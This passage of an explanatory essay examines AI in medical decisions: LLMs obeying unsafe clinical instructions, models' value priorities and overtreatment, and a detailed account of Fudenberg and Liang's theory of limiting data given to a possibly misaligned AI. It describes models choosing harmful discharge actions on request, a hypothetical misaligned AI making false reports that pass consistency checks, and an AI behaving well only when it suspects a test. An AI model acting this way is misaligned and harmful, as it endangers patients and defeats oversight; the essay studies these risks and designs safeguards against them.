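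The payment arrangement in Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot creates a similar conflict of interest. The pilot began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. Under the pilot's published terms, Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for quality measures, so the companies have a financial reason to refuse requests. This does not establish that they refuse treatments patients need. As safeguards, Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse, and it excludes emergency care.

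Payers argue in their defence that unnecessary treatment harms patients as well as budgets. The argument is strong for some of the treatments on WISeR's list. *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley et al., 2002) found that the operation relieved pain no better than a sham procedure. A patient whom a reviewer steers away from it may avoid surgical risks and lose nothing. But the defence depends on which requests the reviewers refuse, and savings alone cannot settle that, because refusing a treatment saves the same amount whether or not the patient needed it.

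### Instructions that serve someone else

A hospital that wants biased recommendations from a general-purpose LLM can instruct the model to give them, without building a biased product. Companies that deploy LLMs usually send standing instructions with each question, and the clinician may never see those instructions. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 LLMs respond when an instruction conflicts with a patient's safety. The team, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, used invented cases and 100 cases adapted from real discharge recommendations. In one of the adapted cases, the chart called for blood tests and a follow-up visit within a week, but the model was then asked to arrange neither in order to reduce workload.

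Each case offered four actions, two unsafe and two safe. Some cases were neutral, and others added social pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Some versions also included a short reminder to verify or escalate any choice that conflicted with safety. The models chose a harmful action in 16.6% of runs without the reminder and 10.1% with it. In the cases based on real discharge notes, the rates were 46.6% and 24.5%.

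Social pressure made little difference. Without the reminder, the models chose a harmful action in 14.3% of neutral runs and 16.0% of runs with an order from a superior. The preprint's rates for individual conditions are all below its overall rate, which is impossible if both cover the same runs. The small gap between conditions is therefore more informative than the exact rates. Most of the harmful choices required no pressure beyond the request itself, so in a hospital, a polite, routine instruction to skip follow-up may be nearly as risky as a threatening one.

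The study's title calls this obedience, but the design does not rule out other explanations. The two unsafe actions were always labeled A and B, so any tendency to choose the first option would raise the harmful rate. The researchers also did not give the cases to human clinicians, who sometimes follow bad orders too. Market Business News, reporting on the version published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, notes that the researchers call the work a proof of concept and do not estimate the risk in working hospitals.

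According to the news report, 19 of the 20 models improved with a reminder, and 80.4% of groups of ten identical runs produced the same kind of answer every time. In the other groups, the answers varied, in some cases between safe and harmful. A hospital that tested an instruction only once could see a safe answer and miss the harmful one.

The reminder works because it is an instruction, and the models follow instructions. For the same reason, a manager can direct a model towards a lighter workload, and a hospital can direct it back towards the patient's interests. The clinician who receives the recommendation has to trust that whoever wrote the instructions put the patient first.

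### Priorities that nobody chose

A model with no sponsor and no hidden instructions still has to choose between reasonable treatments, and those choices can show which values it gives most weight. Medical ethics often describes a doctor's obligations with four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly and balancing one patient's good against the public's). The principles have no fixed ranking. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 LLMs and 25 American physicians rank them in practice.

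The team wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of an LLM, and physicians rejected more than half of the 110 candidate cases. Each dilemma offers two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. The researchers labelled each recommendation +1 if it promotes a principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. For each principle, they then subtracted one recommendation's label from the other's to get a difference, Δ, and looked for the weights, w, that best explained a decision-maker's choices:

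log-odds of choosing recommendation 1 = w(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + w(beneficence) × Δ(beneficence) + w(nonmaleficence) × Δ(nonmaleficence) + w(justice) × Δ(justice)

Suppose recommendation 1 respects a patient's refusal of treatment at the expense of their health, and recommendation 2 does the opposite. The difference between their scores is +2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. For a decision-maker who gives autonomy a weight of 0.8 and beneficence a weight of 0.3, the log-odds are 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, which gives a 73% chance of respecting the refusal. The researchers then converted each set of weights into shares that add up to 100%.

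Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the range of the individual physicians. In the other four (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro), autonomy had a share of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Converting weights to shares makes differences look larger than they are. In the example above, weights of 0.8 and 0.3 would become shares in a ratio of almost 7 to 1, although the decision-maker would still go against the refusal about a quarter of the time.

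The results also depend on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the cases, they agreed with the original labels 70% of the time, and the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. However, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians. The results are therefore more reliable for identifying models that differ from these physicians than for determining exactly what a model values.

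Resembling a physician doesn't guarantee that a model serves the patient either. The comparison group was a small panel of volunteers, recruited mostly through academic medical centres, and patients were not asked what they would choose. The physicians also disagreed with one another, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither recommendation got more than 70% of their votes. A typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. If 100 patients took a dilemma that divides physicians 55 to 45 to different doctors, they would hear both recommendations, but they might all hear the same one if they consulted the same model.

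The model's explanation does not reveal this. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the principles at stake on each side before giving a recommendation. A patient could reasonably conclude that the model had weighed everything and that the decision was close, even though the model would have recommended the same thing on almost every attempt.

A patient might try to correct a model's priorities by stating their own. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this in a small pilot with four models and two cases, a patient having chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case ended with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than its length. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

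With no stated preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When the patient stated a preference, the models reported taking it into account every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, which does not match its index. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the expected direction, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

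Basu interprets the small shifts as a form of misalignment, but no one knows how large they should be. A patient with chest discomfort who dislikes intensive treatment still needs someone to rule out a heart attack, so a good recommendation might hardly change. Shifts in the wrong direction are more worrying, but the pilot can't establish how common they are because it used two cases and relied on the models' self-ratings. It does show that a model's claim to have considered a patient's wishes is poor evidence that they affected its recommendation. When Basu asked GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering, its recommendations shifted slightly less than they had without the list, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

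Some priorities that nobody chose could benefit a company. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 mental health cases. They wrote each case in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the patient. When the question asked about apps, the models recommended two heavily funded commercial products, Headspace and Calm, for every case, including one of ordinary stress that probably needed no treatment. Headspace appeared in 84% of answers when the question mentioned apps, but in only 6.5% when it simply asked what the model would recommend.

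The models also used brand names more often with patients. When they named the antidepressant sertraline, they included the brand name Zoloft in 17% of answers to clinicians and 35% of answers to patients. Flathers and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected marketing, the frequency of the names in training data or a more casual style for lay readers. No one has shown that a manufacturer arranged this difference, but a manufacturer could still benefit from it. Later audits can use these results as a baseline for detecting commercial influence if it grows.

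The same audit contains a case in which caution may serve the developer as much as the patient. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When not prompted about medication, the models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. The researchers also asked some models to rate treatments. Twenty of these never suggested the drug to patients unprompted, yet rated it about as suitable in the patients' version of the case as in the clinicians'. Not naming a stimulant to someone who may have misdiagnosed themselves could be good care, and it could also protect the developer from blame. The comparison is also imperfect because the clinicians' version always named the diagnosis, while the patients' version often only described symptoms.

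### Do models recommend too much care?

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers to this question. The first, in *NEJM AI*, compared care plans from 20 LLMs with those of the physicians who wrote the clinical notes. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the models' plans would have cost an average of $314 per visit at Medicare's rates, against $97 for the physicians'. The second, in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, tested six LLMs using Choosing Wisely, an international initiative that lists tests and treatments patients often don't need. According to UA.News' *Study in Israel*, the models recommended an unnecessary intervention in only 5.4% of responses and wrongly advised against a necessary one in 0.6%.

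| | *NEJM AI* study | *Annals* study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose a care plan from a clinical note | Advise on a scenario about a particular test or treatment |
| Material | 200 outpatient and emergency notes | 15 recommendations, each with 10 scenarios against intervening and 5 in favour |
| Standard of comparison | The physician's plan | The published recommendation |
| Main result | 3.2 times the physicians' cost | 5.4% unnecessary, 0.6% wrongly withheld |

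Much of the contrast comes from what each study counted. The *Annals* rate applies to a single decision, whereas a care plan contains many. If a model considered 20 possible tests at each visit and had a 5.4% chance of wrongly recommending each one, it would add about one unnecessary test per visit. A model could therefore do well on individual questions and still write expensive plans. In the *NEJM AI* study, the physicians ordered no diagnostic tests in 66.5% of cases, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those, depending on the model. Common additions were blood counts, metabolic panels and thyroid tests, which seem reasonable individually, but their costs add up. Testing accounted for $105 of the $217 difference in cost.

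The studies also use different standards for what is unnecessary. The answers to the *Annals* scenarios come from published recommendations, and most of the errors occurred where medical advice is unsettled or the symptom makes a test seem appropriate. The models supported unnecessary ultrasound scans of small nodules found incidentally in 42.8% of responses, and unnecessary electrocardiograms in 28.3%. If the 15 recommendations carry equal weight in the total, these two account for almost nine-tenths of unnecessary interventions, and the average for the other 13 is below 1%. American radiologists and thyroid specialists disagree about when to scan such nodules, so whether some of these responses are errors depends on which specialists are right.

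The *NEJM AI* study compares the AI plans with what a physician did, and a physician can leave out something important. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had omitted. Some of the remaining excess may come from missing information, because the physician had examined the patient and the models had only the note. A doctor who has felt a patient's abdomen may have a good reason not to order a scan but not write it down. A Dartmouth study, described in Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), found a related pattern in draft replies to patients' messages. Clinicians tended to ask questions before suggesting a diagnosis or treatment, while the six LLMs often suggested both right away.

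More care can help or harm the patient. An extra blood test may find untreated diabetes, but scanning a harmless nodule may lead to a biopsy, months of worry and an unnecessary operation. Most of the LLMs' severe errors on the NOHARM benchmark were omissions, so a hospital that instructed a model to recommend less could make these errors more common. If the extra $217 per visit found one treatable illness in every 200 visits, each illness found would cost $43,400. That might be excellent value for an early cancer but poor value for a mild thyroid problem. Neither study followed patients to find out whether the extra care was worth its cost.

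The extra care does not show whose interests the models serve either. A hospital that charges for each test would profit from the more expensive plans and an insurer would lose money, but nothing in the reported results suggests that anyone designed the models to benefit either. The researchers compare the pattern with defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. An LLM does not fear lawsuits, but it may have learned the pattern from the writing of doctors who do. Instructions to save money lowered the cost of the plans without removing the excess, so a hospital can use a prompt to influence this tendency but cannot assume that the prompt will eliminate it.

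## How much patient information to give a model whose aims are unknown

A hospital that can't verify whose interests a model serves can still decide which patient data the model receives. More data would help an aligned model find the patients who need a treatment, but it would also help a misaligned one find the patients it could harm. The economists Fudenberg and Liang, who devised the earlier example of a false report that matches known data, modeled this trade-off mathematically. In their September 2025 version, the hospital controls only the data. In the 2026 revisions, it also controls how many patients receive the treatment, and some of the conclusions change.

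### The decision and the scores

The hospital scores 1 for treating a patient who needs the treatment and −1 for treating one who does not. An untreated patient scores 0 either way, so treating a whole group is worthwhile if at least half of its members need the treatment. If 60 of 100 patients need it, treating everyone scores 60 − 40 = 20. If 40 do, treating everyone scores −20, and treating nobody is better.

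From past data, the hospital knows what share of each subgroup, such as an age bracket, needs the treatment. It then gives the AI a new patient attribute. The hospital knows how common the attribute is but not how it relates to need, while the AI has both pieces of information. The AI reports the share of patients who need treatment in each combination of subgroup and attribute.

The hospital can check whether the report has the right number of patients in each combination and whether the reported need averages to the known figure for each subgroup. If both checks pass, it treats every set of patients in which the reported need is at least half.

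An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned AI, whose goal is the exact opposite of the hospital's, makes the most harmful report that will pass the check. The hospital has to choose the attribute without knowing which kind of AI it has or how useful the attribute really is. The outcome is best when the AI is aligned and the attribute is as informative as the known data allow. It is worst when the AI is misaligned and the true relationship between attribute and need is the one that makes its false report most harmful.

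### A false report that passes the check

Scaled up to 1,000 patients, the earlier example has 400 in need and an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 400 and 600. Without the AI, the hospital treats nobody and scores 0. The false report, which puts need at two-thirds in the larger group and zero in the smaller, leads it to treat the 600. The damage depends on what is true of the attribute:

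| Patients who really need treatment | Score after a true report | Score after the false report |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 in the smaller group, none in the larger | +400 | −600 |
| 300 in the smaller group, 100 in the larger | +200 | −400 |
| 160 in the smaller group, 240 in the larger (40% of each) | 0 | −120 |

The top row contains both the best case and the worst case, because an attribute that lets an aligned AI find every patient who needs treatment also lets a misaligned AI avoid all of them. In the bottom row, the attribute is useless, so a true report has no benefit, but a false one still does harm.

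The hospital can't detect the false report in any of these rows, because its data show how many patients need treatment but not which ones. Consistency with historical data therefore does not establish that an AI is aligned. If the hospital had measured need separately in the two groups, it would detect the false report, but it would not have needed the AI to explain what the attribute meant.

### Limiting how many patients the AI can affect

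The hospital can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that few patients have. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 patients need treatment, and the new attribute separates 10 patients from the other 990. The AI can persuade the hospital to treat the 10 by reporting that they all need it. It can't do the same for the 990, because it would have to report that at least 495 of them need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 250 patients do. The best case is 10 correct treatments, and the worst case is 10 needless ones, or 1% of all patients.

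Up to 250 patients, an attribute that isolates more patients raises the possible gain and the possible loss equally. The score can range from −100 to +100 with 100 patients, and from −250 to +250 with 250. Above 250, the best and worst possible scores both fall. If the attribute isolates 300 patients, at most 250 of them need treatment, so the best score is 250 − 50 = 200 and the worst is −300.

Fudenberg and Liang plot the best case against the worst and define the efficient frontier as the options where the hospital can't improve one case without worsening the other. Here the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1. It runs from the distrust point, where the AI gets no new information and the score is 0 in both cases, to the trust point, where the attribute isolates as many patients as need treatment.

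Where the hospital should be on this line depends on how much weight, α, it puts on the worst case. It maximises

α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

For an attribute that isolates q patients, this equals q × (1 − 2α), which is positive if α is below one half. A hospital whose weight α is below one half should share data up to the trust point, and one whose weight is higher than one half should withhold it. A hospital is indifferent only if its weight is exactly one half.

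Fudenberg and Liang suggest that α could be the probability that the AI is misaligned. A hospital that put this probability at 10% would expect a score of 0.9 × 250 − 0.1 × 250 = 200 from the trust point. But this figure also assumes that the attribute is as informative as possible. If the attribute were useless, an aligned AI would add nothing, while a misaligned one could lead the hospital to treat 250 patients of whom only a quarter needed treatment, for a score of −125. Any chance of misalignment would then be a reason to withhold the attribute. A hospital that is unsure whether new data are useful should therefore be more cautious than the rule of one half implies.

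Rare attributes also add up. Ten attributes that each pick out a different 1% of patients let the AI affect 100 people. A full medical record distinguishes every patient, so a misaligned AI could choose any 500 patients who do not need treatment and report that half of them do. That report would match the known total of 250, and the hospital would treat all 500 needlessly. The loss is twice that at the trust point, but the best case is still +250 because only 250 patients need treatment. In this theory, a full record is worse than one well-chosen attribute.

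### Why one third is the cut-off

The argument so far assumes that the AI cannot make the larger group look worth treating. Let p be the share of patients who need treatment, and suppose the attribute isolates exactly those patients. A misaligned AI can report that everyone who needs treatment is in the other group, which contains 1 − p of the patients. The reported share of that group needing treatment is then p / (1 − p). The hospital treats the group if this share is at least 1/2, so if 2p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/3.

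| Patients who need treatment (of 1,000) | Highest need the AI can report for the others | Does the hospital treat them? |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 of 750 (33%) | No |
| 300 | 300 of 700 (43%) | No |
| 400 | 400 of 600 (67%) | Yes |

At the trust point, the worst case jumps from about 333 needless treatments just below one third to about 667 just above it.

When need is above one third, the hospital can still protect itself by isolating fewer patients. With 400 in need, the AI can make the remaining patients look worth treating only if there are at most 800 of them, since 400 is half of 800. An attribute that isolates slightly fewer than 200 patients therefore keeps the best and worst cases at about +200 and −200. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point. Moving from the hedge point to the trust point raises the best case by 200 but lowers the worst case by 400, which is worthwhile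 only if α is below 1/3. The hospital should hedge if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and withhold the attribute if α is above 1/2.

Isolating 300 patients would be a poor compromise. The best case would be +300, but the AI could have the hospital treat the other 700, at least 100 of whom must need treatment, for a worst case of −500. Choosing between the hedge and trust points by coin toss would give the same best case on average, +300, but an average worst case of −400.

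The same reasoning applies in reverse where most patients need treatment, with a cut-off at two thirds. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital considers ablation in two such subgroups, with 65% and 52% in need. Per 1,000 patients, the possible scores are:

| Need in the subgroup | Trust point (worst, best) | Hedge point (worst, best) | No new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −350, +650 | 0, +600 | +300 |
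| 52% | −480, +520 | 0, +80 | +40 |

Hedging is more worthwhile in the 65% subgroup, where the hospital gives up 50 points in the best case to avoid a loss of 350, than in the 52% subgroup, where it gives up 440 to avoid a loss of 480. As α rises, the hospital therefore starts hedging at 1/8 in the 65% subgroup, but only at about 0.48 in the 52% subgroup. When α reaches one half, the hospital stops giving the AI new data in every subgroup at once.

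### Fixing the number of treatments

In April 2026, Fudenberg and Liang released a revision in which the AI no longer makes a report. The hospital fixes the share of each subgroup that it will treat, and the AI chooses which patients in the subgroup to treat. Fixing the shares is a practical safeguard because a hospital can easily count its ablations, even if it can't judge whether each one was right.

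When 400 of 1,000 patients need treatment, the hospital could fix the number of treatments at 400. An aligned AI would still choose the right patients, while a misaligned AI would choose 400 who did not need treatment, so the worst case is −400 instead of −600. Fudenberg and Liang show in the latest version of their paper, from June 2026, that acting on the AI's report never gives the hospital a better trade-off than fixing treatment rates, and can give it a worse one. The hospital could have fixed in advance whatever number of treatments a report would lead to, and a misaligned AI could not then have changed it.

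This version has no hedge point or one-third cut-off, because both came from letting the AI's report influence how many people the hospital treated. If the AI's data are unrestricted, every subgroup now has a frontier with a slope of −1. A full record is also less dangerous, since the worst case with 250 patients in need and 250 places is −250 instead of −500.

However, limiting treatments does not improve the odds. A hospital that offers 100 places instead of 400 cuts the possible loss from 400 to 100 and the possible gain by the same amount. Fixed limits are also awkward in a clinic, where patients arrive one at a time and someone who clearly needs ablation in December should not be refused because the year's places have gone. A hospital would probably have to use the rate to trigger a review instead, which gives less protection than the theory assumes.

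### Evidence for treatment and evidence against it

To get a better trade-off, the hospital has to limit what the data can reveal about need. In the June version, it chooses data for which it can set a floor and a ceiling on the share of patients who need treatment in any set, whatever the AI learns about that set.

Fudenberg and Liang work through a case in which 4/9 of patients need treatment and the hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. Out of 900 patients, 400 need treatment. If the data are unrestricted and the hospital offers 400 places, the score ranges from −400 to +400 and the weighted score is −100, so the hospital would do better without the AI. Suppose the hospital instead uses data with a floor of one third and no ceiling, and offers 150 places. In the best case, all 150 treated patients need treatment, and the score is +150. In the worst case, the AI picks the least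 suitable patients it can find, but a third of them still need treatment, so the score is 50 − 100 = −50. The weighted score is 5/8 × (−50) + 3/8 × 150 = 25, so the AI is worth using.

The floor helps because the two kinds of AI need different information. The hospital's default is to treat nobody, so an aligned AI is useful only if it can find patients who clearly need treatment. Proof that a patient does not need treatment helps it little, since that patient would go untreated anyway. A misaligned AI needs that proof to find people to treat needlessly. The hospital should therefore give the AI data that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove that a patient does not.

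When fewer than half of patients need treatment, the best ceiling is always 100%. The best floor is

1 − √((1 − p) / 2α)

as long as α lies between (1 − p)/2 and 1/(2(1 − p)). With p = 4/9 and α = 5/8, this gives one third. If α is lower than that range, the hospital should not restrict the data at all, and if it is higher, it should not rely on the AI.

The September 2025 version proves this rule only where at most a third of patients need treatment. The June version extends it and shows that it reverses when more than half do. If 70% of patients need a treatment, the default is to treat everyone, and an aligned AI helps by identifying the 30% who don't need it. The data should then be strong enough to justify withholding treatment but never to prove that a patient needs it, because a misaligned AI would use such proof to choose whom to deprive. Under both rules, the data can justify overriding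 the hospital's default but can't fully confirm it.

The June version also changes the order in which a hospital should stop relying on the AI. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups and invented rates of need. Their formulas give these values of α:

| Age group | Need | Restrict the data above | Stop relying on the AI at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
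| Over 75 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Reliance on the AI lasts longest in age groups where the share of patients who need treatment is closest to one half. The floor on need can't be higher than the group's average need. In the oldest group, that limits it to 10%, so a misaligned AI could always find patients of whom at least 90% did not need treatment. In the youngest group, the floor can be as high as 44%, and at that level even the worst choice of patients does little net harm.

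Under the September 2025 rules, the hospital would have restricted the AI first for the youngest group, at an α of about 0.43, and left it full influence over the oldest patients until α reached one half. The order therefore depends on which controls the hospital has and on the scores for benefit and harm. If a needless treatment did three times as much harm as a needed one did good, treatment would be worthwhile only where at least 75% of patients needed it. Fudenberg and Liang show that the order would then depend on an adjusted distance from that threshold.

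It is hard to see how a hospital would establish a floor. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that doctors might believe that some patterns of arrhythmia are strong evidence for ablation but that no pattern is decisive evidence against it. But that belief is about how the data relate to need, which the hospital does not know. The hospital could establish a floor for some patients by flagging 150 of the 900 and giving the AI identical information about the other 750. Even if all 150 flagged patients needed treatment, 250 of the others would too, so the share needing treatment in that larger group could not fall below one third. This calculation does not guarantee a floor for the flagged patients, so the hospital would have to rely on medical knowledge for them.

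### Testing the assumptions

The hospital's protection depends on an accurate estimate of how many patients need treatment. Fudenberg and Liang assume an idealised data set that gives this figure for each subgroup. Hospital records usually contain success rates instead, which overstate need if some treated patients would have done as well without the treatment.

Suppose a hospital believes that 400 of its 1,000 patients need a treatment when the true number is 250, and gives the AI an attribute that happens to isolate those 250. The AI can report that none of them needs treatment and that 400 of the other 750 do. Because 53% of the 750 then appear to need treatment, the hospital treats all of them needlessly. With the correct figure, the worst case would have been 250. Fixing the number of treatments at 400 would limit the loss to 400, but then even an aligned AI would have to treat 150 people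 who did not need it.

The assumption that the hospital can choose attributes freely is also unrealistic. Fudenberg and Liang assume that every possible split of the patients matches some attribute, such as having a TikTok account, which is common among the young and rare among the old. A hospital can only use the data it holds. If 37% of its patients went to university, giving the AI that attribute lets it affect either 37% or 63% of them, and the hospital can't choose 10% instead.

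A single attribute that identified everyone in need would be a perfect diagnostic test, and doctors who had one would hardly need the AI. In practice, an aligned AI would have to combine many weak attributes, so the full record that looks purely dangerous in the theory may be the only way to get much benefit. The June version partly avoids this problem, because once the hospital can fix treatment rates and limit what the data reveal, controlling how many patients have an attribute adds nothing. A hospital that wants the AI to affect at most 1% of patients can offer treatment to 1% of them.

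The theory covers a single round of decisions, and a crude lie would be much harder to sustain over several. According to the false report about the group of 600, two-thirds of those treated need the treatment. If nobody benefited and doctors could see this, ten patients would be enough to discredit the report, because the chance of that result at the reported rate is 1 in 59,049. However, doctors can't observe the treatment effect in an individual patient. A capable misaligned AI could also give good advice until the hospital relied on it, or distort its reports by only a few percentage points. Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated decisions to future work, but note that early use would help a hospital learn whether the AI is aligned, at the risk of harming the first patients.

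The hospital in the theory can't run trials either. A randomised trial that recorded the new attribute would measure the average treatment effect in each group the attribute defines and could rule out the crudest lies, but no hospital could run a trial for every combination of attributes in a medical record. A hospital could also test the AI directly. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider an AI that can't tell whether a task is real or a test, so a misaligned one either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection.

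### If the AI is biased and not hostile

The most extreme assumption is that a misaligned AI can identify every patient's need and has the opposite goal to the hospital's. No known case of commercial influence resembles this. Practice Fusion's sponsor wanted more opioid prescriptions, but there is no sign that it preferred them to go to patients who did not need them. Fudenberg and Liang write in the June version that a misaligned AI need not be malicious, and give training on a proxy as an example, but their worst case still assumes an AI with the opposite goal. This is a valid limit because no other AI could do more harm under the same rules, though it may be far worse than anything a merely biased AI would do.

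An AI's training might reward it for every treatment, whoever receives it. Suppose the hospital again has 1,000 patients, 400 of them in need, and an attribute that splits them 400 to 600. This AI would make the same false report as the hostile one, because the report leads to 600 treatments instead of 400. It could do so without knowing who needs treatment. If the attribute happened to isolate the patients in need, the result would be equally bad, at −600.

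The lesson about consistency with historical data therefore also holds when the AI is biased rather than hostile. So does the one-third cut-off, because it depends on which reports the hospital would accept, not on why the AI makes them. Fixing the number of treatments works even better against a biased AI than against a hostile one. A hostile AI could still cause a loss of 400, but an AI biased towards more treatment gains nothing by choosing the wrong patients once the number is fixed. If it gives patients' interests any weight, it will choose the 400 who need treatment.

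Fixing the number of patients treated is less effective against an AI that favours certain patients. Suppose half of the patients in need and half of the others have generous insurance, and the AI adds a bonus to the hospital's score for each well-insured patient treated. With a bonus of 1, a poorly insured patient who needs treatment is worth 1 to the AI, and a well-insured patient who does not need it is worth −1 + 1 = 0, so the AI still chooses the 400 patients in need. With a bonus of 3, the poorly insured patient is still worth 1, but the well-insured patient is now worth 2. The AI then treats the 200 well-insured patients who need it and gives the other 200 places to well-insured patients who do not. The hospital's score falls to 0, which eliminates the whole benefit of using the AI even though nobody intended harm.

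The smaller bonus does no harm only because this AI identifies exactly who needs treatment. A real model's predictions are often uncertain, so even a slight bias could decide the close cases.

Fudenberg and Liang's advice about data doesn't fit this example well. They would restrict data that reveal who does not need treatment, but accurate information about need kept the smaller bonus from doing harm. The hospital would do better to withhold insurance status, as long as the AI couldn't infer it from other data. Data that reveal need are dangerous with a hostile AI, while the danger with a biased one comes from data that reveal the patient characteristics it favours, so a hospital that doesn't know which kind it has can't fully follow both pieces of advice.

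If the AI might be only partly aligned, the trade-off of one unit of gain for one unit of loss also no longer holds, because it depends on the two kinds of AI being exactly opposed. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment as an open question. They also note that their proof in the September 2025 version that a yes/no attribute is always sufficient would fail in this case.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) addresses partial alignment more directly. It proves that handing every decision to an AI is rational only when the AI's values are very close to those of the person relying on it. With moderate misalignment, handing over particular kinds of decision can still be rational if the AI's greater knowledge or ability makes up for the difference in values. This supports relying on an AI in some subgroups and not in others, as Fudenberg and Liang recommend, but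 the right subgroups may differ from theirs. A biased AI might be safest to rely on for decisions in which no sponsor has a stake, whether or not need is close to one half.

### The greedy doctor

The greedy doctor problem is a thought experiment about the same ignorance, but the patient tries to control the expert through payment rather than information. A rich patient with no medical knowledge hires a doctor who cares only about money. The patient can't tell whether the doctor's diagnosis is true, so the problem is to find a payment scheme that produces honest diagnoses.

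The obvious ways to pay a doctor fail. A doctor paid for each illness found will diagnose many, and one paid for each clean bill of health will find nothing wrong. A flat fee removes the reason to lie but gives the doctor no reason to examine the patient. Paying for each year the patient lives rewards something that matters, but a sufficiently greedy doctor might keep the patient alive in a coma.

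Hiring two doctors and paying them only when they agree does not work either, because both can give whichever answer earns them money. In a cleverer version, one doctor earns money only when both say "healthy" and the other only when both say "treat". Each needs the other's cooperation, and reporting the patient's true condition is a convenient way to coordinate. But they could earn just as much by always reporting the opposite of what they saw, or by alternating between the two answers regardless of the patient's health.

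Another scheme adds a detective who tries to predict the doctor's next diagnosis from the earlier ones. The detective earns money for each correct prediction, and the doctor for each wrong one. In a simulation where a coin toss decided whether the patient was ill, a program in the doctor's role learned to stay unpredictable by basing its diagnoses on the coin. In about half the runs it reported the opposite of the truth, because the reversed diagnoses were just as unpredictable and earned just as much.

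This closely resembles the false report in Fudenberg and Liang's example. Both the detective and the hospital check a pattern in what the expert says, and a reversed answer can have the same pattern as a true one. To tell the two answers apart, the patient or the hospital needs some evidence of what happened after the treatment.

A limit on data or on the number of treatments works whatever the expert's motive, even if nobody has identified it, but it can't give the expert a reason to choose correctly. For example, a greedy doctor who had to give exactly 400 treatments, for the same fee each, would have no reason to lie but might pick the patients at random. On average, 160 of them would need the treatment and 240 would not, for a score of −80, which is worse than treating nobody.

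Payment that depends on how patients fare can supply the missing reason, but only to someone who wants the money. A hospital can put such terms in its contract with the company that sells a model, which gives the company a motive to look for priorities the model picked up in training. The terms do not change those priorities unless the company can find them.

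## What different kinds of patient data do to recommendations

In Fudenberg and Liang's theory, a blood test and an insurance plan differ only in how well they separate patients who need a treatment from those who do not. Real AI models also respond to the information's wording, its author and what else it suggests about the patient. Researchers usually measure this by changing one part of a case while keeping the medical facts the same, then checking whether the recommendation changes.

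### Physiological data

Scans, heart tracings, blood tests and vital signs are usually the most useful data for choosing a treatment. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the size of her left atrium affects how likely the benefit of ablation is to last, and her kidney function affects which dose of a blood thinner is safe.

Some measuring devices make systematic errors. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tend to read too high in people with dark skin. If a patient's true level is 88% and the device shows 92%, a model that recommends oxygen when the reading is below 90% will not recommend it for that patient. The model could not allow for this error from the reading alone, but it could if it were also given the patient's skin colour.

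### Demographic labels

Age, sex and ancestry can matter to a treatment decision. Age changes the risk of surgery, the normal range of many blood tests differs by sex, and some inherited diseases are more common in some populations. A demographic label is a problem when it changes the advice for patients whose medical situation is the same.

Before their work on unsafe instructions, Omar and colleagues ran a large experiment on such labels, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social and demographic background. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency,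 tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

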